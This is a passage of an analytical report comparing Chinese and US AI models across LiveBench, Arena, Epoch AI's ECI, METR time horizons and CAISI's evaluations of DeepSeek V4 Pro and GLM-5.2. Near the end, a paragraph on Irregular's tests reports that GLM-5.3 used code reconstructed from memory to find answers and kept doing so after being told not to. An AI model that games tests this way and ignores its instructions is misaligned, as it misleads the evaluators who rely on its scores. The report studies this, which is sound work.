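In October, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 out of 100 on LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The gap is 2.3 points, or just under 3 percent of the higher score. It is relatively larger when measured by points lost, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14 percent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's model lost.

Both percentages are correct. The smaller one is more useful for comparing how many tasks each model can do, but the larger one may matter more to a company that has to pay someone to fix each failure.

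As scores approach 100, the first percentage shrinks almost automatically. Statisticians often correct for this with the logit, which for a score p between 0 and 1 is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A rise from 90 to 95 percent is larger on this scale than one from 50 to 60. In the table below, two invented models stay exactly 0.5 apart on the logit scale while the test gets easier for both.

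| Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's score is lower by | Follower fails more often by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47.6 | 21 percent | 31 percent |
| 80 | 70.8 | 11 percent | 46 percent |
| 95 | 92.0 | 3 percent | 60 percent |

The score gap falls from 21 to 3 percent, even though the follower has not gained on the leader by the logit measure. Similar compression also appears in real data. scaling01 compared the Artificial Analysis index with the ECI, which has no maximum, and found that applying the logit to the index reduced their average mismatch by 37 percent.

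Compression probably doesn't explain most of the narrowing on LiveBench, however. The October gap is about 0.16 on the logit scale. With the same logit gap in May, the Chinese model would have trailed by 9 percent only if the leading model had scored about 42. The leader scored 83.4 in October, so the top score would have had to roughly double in five months. A 15 percent gap would have been impossible at any score. Unless LiveBench changed its questions a great deal, Chinese models gained ground on the kinds of tasks it tests.

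Compression doesn't reconcile LiveBench with Artificial Analysis either. If a model trailed Anthropic's on LiveBench by as much as K3.1 Pro trails Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis, measured on the logit scale, it would have scored about 71, ten points less than V4.1-Flash. The calculation is rough because an average of several tests doesn't behave exactly like a single test, but it suggests that the choice of tests and models accounts for much of the difference between 3 and 28 percent.

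### Private testing on Arena

A ranking can also favour companies that get more attempts. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million Arena comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let some developers test unreleased variants anonymously and publish only the result they liked best. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena with its own models.

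Luck alone can then raise the published score even when the variants are equally good, just as it can with repeated submissions to Hugging Face's leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would typically be rated about 20 points too high.

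Real variants differ in quality, so a developer gains more by choosing among them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper inconsistently reports it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Their live tests are better evidence of the effect's size, though they involved only two pairs.

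Some developers also got far more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. On the busiest days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34 percent of battles. The founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), described an algorithm for choosing pairs of models efficiently, but Singh and colleagues argue that Arena did not follow it.

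In one experiment, replacing 70 percent of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test that resembles Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks, so a developer could climb the Arena ranking this way without making its model much better in general.

Arena rejected the charge of unfairness. According to TechCrunch, it replied that it had described pre-release testing publicly since March 2024 and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public couldn't use. Ion Stoica, an Arena co-founder, said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Arena was more receptive to criticism of how it chose models for battles and indicated that it would change its method. Earlier that month, it had promised stricter submission rules after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one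 Meta released.

According to the study, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most from private testing. Smaller companies used it less, and Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic groups. Most leading Chinese models at the time were open-weight, and Arena showed open-weight models less often and removed them more often. If these practices distorted the comparison between Chinese and US models in early 2025, they probably made the Chinese models look worse. The same may not be true in 2026, since Chinese developers can also test several variants.

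### Which claims the rankings support

The evidence that K3 was among the best coding models in July is fairly strong, because Moonshot's table, the blind votes on Arena and the Artificial Analysis index use different methods and all support it. Lea's series is also evidence that Chinese models came closer to US models on LiveBench between May and October.

Neither result shows that China has caught up overall. Zvi criticized Axios for declaring in a headline that America's lead had been erased, based on one Arena ranking. He estimates that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, more likely six, and thinks it did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use. These are one person's judgements from the days after the launch, but Moonshot also acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and Sol.

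The 3 percent figure also can't be converted into months without knowing when a US model first reached DeepSeek's score on the same questions. LiveBench could measure this by running older US models on its current version. The gap might be a few weeks or most of a year.

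## Composite indices that express the gap in months

Public rankings such as LiveBench give the gap between Chinese and US models in points. To express it in months, researchers need to know when US models reached each level, which requires a scale that covers several years of models. But Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old and new benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

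### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

The ECI borrows item response theory from the statistics of exams. In this theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. As scaling01 explains, the ECI applies the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula is

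predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models.

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 140) | Hard test (difficulty 160) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 percent | not tested | 150 |
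| B | not tested | 27 percent | 150 |
| C | 50 percent | 12 percent | 140 |

The formula gives models A and B the same capability even though they have no test in common. It can compare them because model C took both tests, and C's scores show how much harder the second one is. Without C or another model that took both, nobody could tell whether B's 27 percent was better or worse than A's 73. The real index has many such links, so Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark without retesting every old model on it. Unlike Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI doesn't set the weight of each benchmark by hand, but it still has to choose which benchmarks to include.

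The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and difficulty score would not change its predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. As with Arena ratings, it is meaningless to express one ECI score as a percentage of another.

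Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty of a score by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, with some repeated and others left out, and refits the statistical model. It does this 500 times and takes the middle 90 percent of each language model's scores as its confidence interval. Kimi K3's score is 157.3, with an interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The interval shows how much the score depends on which results are available. It doesn't account for contamination, or for the possibility that the benchmarks as a group suit one country's models better.

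### Two estimates that compare different groups

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading US model last had the same score or a lower one, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024, 14 months after its release. Every model that set a new record on the index over these years came from a US developer. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

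Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of about three months since January 2023. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found an average gap of four months and eight ECI points.

The four-month and seven-month figures compare different groups, so the first is not an update of the second. The open-weight group includes US models. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, temporarily eliminating the open-closed gap. Both models came from US companies. The best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored about 125, slightly less than GPT-4 from March 2023.

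A closed Chinese model, on the other hand, counts only in the comparison between countries. For a week at the beginning of April 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a service. Such cases were rare enough that Epoch AI considered the two gaps very similar. The gaps may differ more if more Chinese flagships stay closed, as Qwen4-Max has.

The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, and four months is well within its 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI also changed its method, averaging over score levels in October and over days in 2026. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after three months, and no better open-weight model appears for the next six months, averaging over score levels gives a lag of three months. Averaging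 over days gives six, because the lag grows from three months to nine during that period.

### Why eight points became four months

Since September 2024, the US frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models should correspond to

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

But Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from its rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5 percent of bootstrap samples. An open-weight model can therefore count as caught up even when the closed model is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

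The remaining month comes from the uneven pace of releases. Kimi K2.6, which came out on April 20, 2026, is a good example. On Epoch AI's September figures it scored 151.0, ahead of GPT-5 Pro at 150.3 but behind Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. There are three ways to work out its lag on that day:

- **By score:** US models first exceeded 151.0 on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The lag is five months.
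- **With a tolerance:** if the two-point difference from Gemini 3 Pro could be chance, K2.6 counts as its equal. The clock then starts on December 11, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag is 4.3 months.
- **By the trend:** the best US model on April 20 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6. K2.6 was 7.6 points behind, which at 14 points a year is 6.5 months.

The trend gives the longest lag because US models gained about eight points between mid-November and early March, twice the usual speed, so they built up their lead in less time than the trend implies. In a slow period, the trend would understate the lag. The error would be much larger for older models, since the frontier gained only six points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A seven-point gap was equivalent to 14 months then, compared with six now.

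Six months seems a better single estimate of the open-weight lag than four. The 5 percent rule favors the follower when scores are uncertain, so a poorly tested model counts as caught up more easily than a well-tested one. In Epoch AI's data for the May analysis, K2.6 had an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which had narrowed to 149.4 to 152.6 by September. Repeating the analysis with the newer data might therefore produce a longer lag for the same months, even if no model had changed.

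Under the stricter rule, the open-weight lag is six months, which is also close to the seven-month average for Chinese models. The four-month and seven-month estimates therefore differ mostly because their tolerances differ.

### Kimi K3 and the models without a score

scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI in July, before Epoch AI had published one, and got 155.5. That placed K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's figures of September 1 give K3 a higher score, 157.3, but the scores of the US models had risen too. K3 is still between the same two models, so the estimate stands. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 had put the same model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

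The interval around K3's score is wide. At its lower end, K3 would fall just short of GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and the lag on K3's release day would have been about seven months. At its upper end, K3 would beat GPT-5.4 Pro but not GPT-5.5 Pro from April, and the lag would have been less than three months.

K3 was not far ahead of other Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, scored 156.4, and DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 155.2. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, scored 152.0. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 1.3 points below GPT-5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

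The September data has no scores for several important models. GLM-5.3 is missing, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and the US model Claude Opus 5.5 came out too late to be included. The data therefore can't be used to estimate the lag between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. The table also has no models from ByteDance or Xiaomi. If ByteDance's best model were stronger than K3, the index would overstate China's lag.

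### Whether the lag is shrinking

The table below uses Epoch AI's September scores to follow the lag beyond December 2025, when its published average for the US and China ends. It shows the best Chinese model on seven dates, three months apart. The higher lag figure is measured from the release of the strongest record-setting US model that the Chinese model beats, and the lower one from the release of the next US record-holder, which the Chinese model doesn't match.

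| Date | Best Chinese model | ECI | Points behind best US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| June 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 142.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 to 8.6 |
| September 1, 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 to 5.1 |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| March 1, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 8.7 |
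| June 1, 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.7 to 6.4 |
| September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 to 6.8 |

The lag rises and falls with no clear trend. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. It was shortest in early 2025, because of DeepSeek-R1, and longest in the winter and spring of 2026. Over the whole period, it is best described as steady at around six or seven months.

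In the last two rows, the score gap fell from 8.2 points in June 2026 to 5.2 in September, but the lag in months hardly moved. The scores alone therefore suggest faster catching up than the lag does. Chinese models gained almost four points, while the best US score rose by less than one, from 161.7 to 162.5, when Epoch AI's trend would have put it at about 165. The lag depends instead on when US models passed K3's level, which they did in early 2026. If US releases return to their trend, the score gap will widen again even if Chinese developers keep up their pace.

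The intervals are too wide to detect a slow change. K3's score could be off by about 2.5 points either way, which is about two months of progress at 14 points a year. A lag that had shrunk from seven months to five over the past year would look much the same in this data as one that hadn't shrunk. A fall from seven months to one would be easy to see, and the ECI shows no such fall.

Projections are even less certain. In July, scaling01 fitted trends to both indices and projected that Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never catch up on the ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, partly because developers can train directly for the kinds of task that dominate the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI trends of individual developers do little to show which projection is right. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with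 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic, but each rate is based on only a handful of models.

The ECI may also overstate Chinese models' capabilities. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, perhaps because their developers optimize harder for public ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai has a motive to do this, since scores on the Artificial Analysis index and similar rankings directly affect its share price. But Interconnects thinks Z.ai cares only slightly more about such scores than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and describes subtle tuning to benchmarks as standard across the industry. It reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they're behind.

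### Hard mathematics and long tasks

The ECI gives each model a single number, which works well only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Such a number doesn't show, for example, that K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking in July but was far behind on the hardest part of FrontierMath.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems, divided into four tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. K3 solved about 39 percent of Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. scaling01 reports that K3 also did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old by then. K3 therefore lagged by more than seven months on this kind of mathematics, compared with about five on the ECI as a whole.

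Earlier Chinese models seem to have had the same weakness. AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, a secondhand account of Epoch AI's results, reports a lag of about seven months on Tiers 1 to 3 around the time of GPT-5.2 and says the gap was more obvious on harder problems.

FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so these results aren't a separate check on the index. They do help explain why K3 looked closer to the frontier on rankings that leave out hard mathematics.

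The research group METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

A lag in months can be converted into a ratio of time horizons. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can handle doubles about every four months. If a Chinese model is L months behind, the US frontier should handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long. K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months gives a ratio of 2.1 to 2.5. At the upper end, the US frontier would handle five-hour tasks if K3 handled two-hour ones. This assumes that K3 trails by as much on long tasks as on the ECI's benchmarks. Its mathematics results show that such an assumption can be badly wrong, so only direct tests of K3 on long tasks could confirm the ratio.

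### Models that developers hold back

All these lags count from public release dates, but developers finish and use models before releasing them. Epoch AI says this may make its estimates too low, since leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, as part of Project Glasswing, but employees had been able to use a version, possibly not the same one, since February 24, six weeks earlier. The September ECI data has no score for Mythos Preview, but scaling01 estimated one of about 161 by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. That is roughly three points above the best US model with a public ECI score at the time.

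Leaving out such a model makes the score gap too small, but it doesn't affect K3's lag, which is counted from when US models reached K3's level. Mythos Preview was well above that level. The omission does affect estimates of how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best model. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and projected in July that a Chinese model would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90 percent range of nine to 14 months. Counting from February 24 instead would add six weeks. Epoch AI's September scores for K3 and the leading US models are higher than those scaling01 used, so the projected date might change in either direction.

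For the ordinary, backward-looking lag, what matters is how long each side holds its models:

lag in development = lag in release + US holding time − Chinese holding time

If US developers held models for six weeks before release and Chinese developers for two, the real lag would be about a month longer than the lag between public releases. If both held them for six weeks, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 thinks US developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, and that this could add about a month to the real lag.

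An unreleased model doesn't always advance the frontier, though. When K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already building Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, which could restore some of the US lead. Anthropic released Opus 5 a week later. Its ECI score was 161.6, slightly below that of Claude Fable 5, which had been available since June, so counting Opus 5 before its release would not have moved the US frontier.

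Chinese developers hold models back too. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and has yet to publish those of GLM-5.4. Such a delay lengthens the open-weight lag. It doesn't affect the lag between the two countries if customers can already use the model through a service, because testers can score it without the weights. China would look further behind than it is only if a Chinese company kept a model entirely to itself.

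## US government tests with unpublished questions

CAISI has access to tests with unpublished questions, so it can check Epoch AI's warning that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. It downloads a Chinese model's weights, runs the model on its own servers and gives US models the same tasks. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model came close to the best US model on public mathematics and science tests, but scored little more than half as high as the best US model on two tests with unpublished questions.

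### CAISI's general evaluations

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which a model fixes faults in real software, the best US model scored 66.7 percent and V3.1 scored 54.8 percent. That is a gap of about 12 percentage points, which means the US model solved 22 percent more tasks.

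In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored an average of 4.3 points higher than V3.1 on eight tests, and trailed OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old, on seven of them. The gap with GPT-5 was half a point on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 33.5 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

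CAISI next evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is the source of the eight-month figure. It then evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its later assessments covered only cybersecurity. It published one jointly with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The other, from September, covered GLM-5.3, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

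### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains. Two of the nine are held-out. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language. Its score is the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. The other, ARC-AGI-2, measures abstract reasoning. CAISI used a set of its questions that the ARC Prize Foundation calls "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

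The other seven tests, including SWE-Bench Verified, are public. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult security puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain advanced science questions, and three others use problems from high-school maths competitions.

The scores below are percentages, except for the last row, which gives CAISI's combined measure of ability.

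| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
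| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the security puzzles and estimated its score from those. It has no ARC-AGI-2 result for GPT-5.4 mini because of a technical problem.

CAISI says it committed to these tests in advance and did not choose them for their results. It ran V4 Pro at maximum effort with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also repeated GPQA-Diamond to check its set-up for mistakes, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. On agent tasks, all the models ran in the same harness, which avoids one of the problems with Moonshot's table for Kimi K3.

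The models also had equal budgets on these tasks: 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million each for PortBench and the security puzzles. CAISI defines weighted tokens as

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

An agent's total input can be far larger than its unique input, because it may reread the record of its earlier work at every step. For example, a model might write 200,000 tokens and read 400,000 unique ones, but reread them until its total input reaches 10 million. Its weighted total would be 200,000 tokens for output, 92,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input. That adds up to 492,000, almost the whole budget for SWE-Bench Verified.

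Equal token budgets prevent a model from doing better just by working longer. But the scores don't reflect that a model with a lower price per token could do more work for the same money. CAISI gives no scores for larger budgets, which would show whether V4 Pro ran out of tokens on tasks it could have solved.

### How the scores become a lag of eight months

CAISI combines the scores with item response theory, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. CAISI instead estimates a difficulty for each individual task and leaves out the slope. Its formula is

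chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI fits this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that help place older models on the same scale.

The formula gives the difference between two abilities a simple meaning in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4. If one model has a higher ability than another, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point difference means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so

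ratio of odds = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

In May, CAISI described the scale as tripling the odds for every 200 points, which gives a ratio of about 12.5. The other description, ten times the odds for every 400 points, works out to 3.16 times per 200, so the two differ only by rounding.

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 93 percent |
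| 90 percent | 99 percent |

A 14-fold advantage is compatible with the smaller gaps in the main table because GPT-5.5 can gain very little on tasks that V4 Pro already solves almost every time. Suppose V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 90 percent chance in the other half. V4 Pro would average 50 percent, and GPT-5.5 would average 80. The actual scores on PortBench were 44 and 78.

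To express the capability gap in months, CAISI matched V4 Pro with a US model of about the same capability, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew trend lines through the results of each country's successive best models, and the US line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

Random error in the scores hardly affects this result, and the choice of tests matters much more. CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's ability has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the best US score rose from about 800 to 1260 in roughly eight months, it gained almost 60 points a month, so the margin equals about half a month of progress.

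### Why V4 Pro did worse on the held-out tests

GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the six public tests, which cover mathematics and science and include SWE-Bench Verified, and by 33.5 points on the two held-out tests. V4 Pro led Opus 4.6 by 0.7 points on the public tests but trailed it by 16.5 on the held-out ones.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months. CAISI found that the scores in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's own scores on the six public tests also put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6. But V4 Pro did much worse on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security puzzles, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. The two organizations can therefore arrive at different lags even if all their scores are accurate.

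Contamination is one possible reason for V4 Pro's uneven results, since it raises scores on public questions more than on private ones. But the held-out tests also measure different skills. PortBench requires completing a long programming task and ARC-AGI-2 requires solving unfamiliar puzzles, and V4 Pro may be weaker at both. Most of the public tests also leave less room for a strong model to outscore the others.

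Other models' results help weigh these explanations. The table shows how many points below GPT-5.5 each model scored. The GLM-5.2 figures come from CAISI's July assessment.

| Tests | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public tests (average) | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| PortBench (held-out) | 18 | 37 | 34 | 36 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 16 | no result | 33 | no result |
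| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | 25 | 39 | 39 | 31 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper US model, showed almost the same pattern as V4 Pro, trailing by 7 points on the six public tests and by 37 on PortBench. V4 Pro also had its largest gap on the security puzzles, which are public. Both results suggest that V4 Pro is weak at a certain kind of task, whether or not the questions are public. They don't rule out contamination, since OpenAI could also have trained GPT-5.4 mini on public questions, and the solutions to the public puzzles may be hard to find.

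The ceiling on scores explains only part of why V4 Pro trails by less on the public tests than on the held-out ones. In mathematics, all four models in CAISI's main table scored at least 90 percent, so no gap could exceed 10 points. But GPT-5.5 scored about 80 percent on two other public tests, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, and about the same on the two held-out tests. V4 Pro could therefore have trailed it by about as much on any of the four, but the gaps were 7 and 5 points on the public tests and 34 and 33 on the held-out ones. FrontierScience may have few questions of the right difficulty to separate these models, since all four models scored between 72 and 79 percent on it.

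There is direct evidence that GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, relies on memory in some tests. The security company Irregular inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and had the model look for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs this code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported what the model had already found. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

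Irregular's results show that keeping questions unpublished does not fully prevent models from using memorized code. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the results do not show that memorization helps Chinese models more than US ones. If the tools in PortBench are open-source, a model may have memorized their code, or versions of them in other languages. CAISI does not say in its descriptions where the tools come from.

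Testers could separate contamination from a difference in skills by writing new questions like those in SWE-Bench Verified and checking whether V4 Pro's score falls further than GPT-5.5's. V4 Pro's April weights are fixed, so its training data cannot include questions written after April.

If GPT-5.5 dropped from 81 to 76 percent on the new questions and V4 Pro from 74 to 54, the shared 5-point drop could mean that the new questions are harder. The other 15 points of V4 Pro's drop would be evidence that it had benefited more from seeing the old ones. If V4 Pro dropped only to 69, contamination would not explain why the two models are so close on SWE-Bench Verified. With a standard error of about two points on each of the four scores, this method could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more between the two models' drops. Tests that already have public and private questions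 of equal difficulty would allow the same comparison without new questions.

For now, a difference in skills seems the better explanation, mainly because of the evidence from GPT-5.4 mini and the security puzzles. If so, V4 Pro was close to the frontier in exam-style mathematics and science but far behind in long programming jobs, security work and abstract puzzles. If contamination is important instead, V4 Pro was also further behind in mathematics and science than its scores suggest.

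### Whether the lag fell between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 scored only 1.5 points higher than V4 Pro on average across the eight tests that both took. It scored 7 points higher on the security puzzles and 2 points lower on PortBench, though the PortBench difference is well within the margin of error.

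The tests had also changed. CAISI's July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known faults in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Without a lag for V4 Pro on the July tests, it is unclear how much of the two-month fall came from this change, so the fall is weak evidence that Chinese models were catching up. The ECI also shows no clear trend over that period.

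Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below Opus 4.8 in CAISI's tests. It scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, 12 points below Opus 4.8, and 42 percent on PortBench, 19 points below. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even Opus 4.6. Z.ai assumed that the models used similar numbers of tokens, so different token budgets might explain some of the disagreement.

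### What V4 Pro costs to use

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of a US model. It excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it.

The range is wide partly because the two companies price different kinds of token differently.

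| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input stored from earlier requests | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If both models use the same number of tokens, a short question with 20,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output would cost about 5.2 cents on V4 Pro and 3.8 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. A long job with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of stored input and 50,000 of output would cost about 38 cents on V4 Pro and 45 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's low price for stored input makes V4 Pro relatively cheaper for agents that keep rereading their earlier work.

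CAISI's cost comparison is narrow. It counts only tasks both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. It also omits PortBench, because CAISI's cost method cannot yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of the technical problem. CAISI's price filter could also exclude a model that costs more per token but less per task. For example, a model priced at $10 per million tokens that needs 50,000 tokens for a task costs 50 cents, while one priced at $3.48 that needs 200,000 costs 70 cents.

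The result therefore shows only that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than one US model of similar ability, on tasks that both could do. The comparison did not include GPT-5.5, which was far more capable.

### How far to trust CAISI's results

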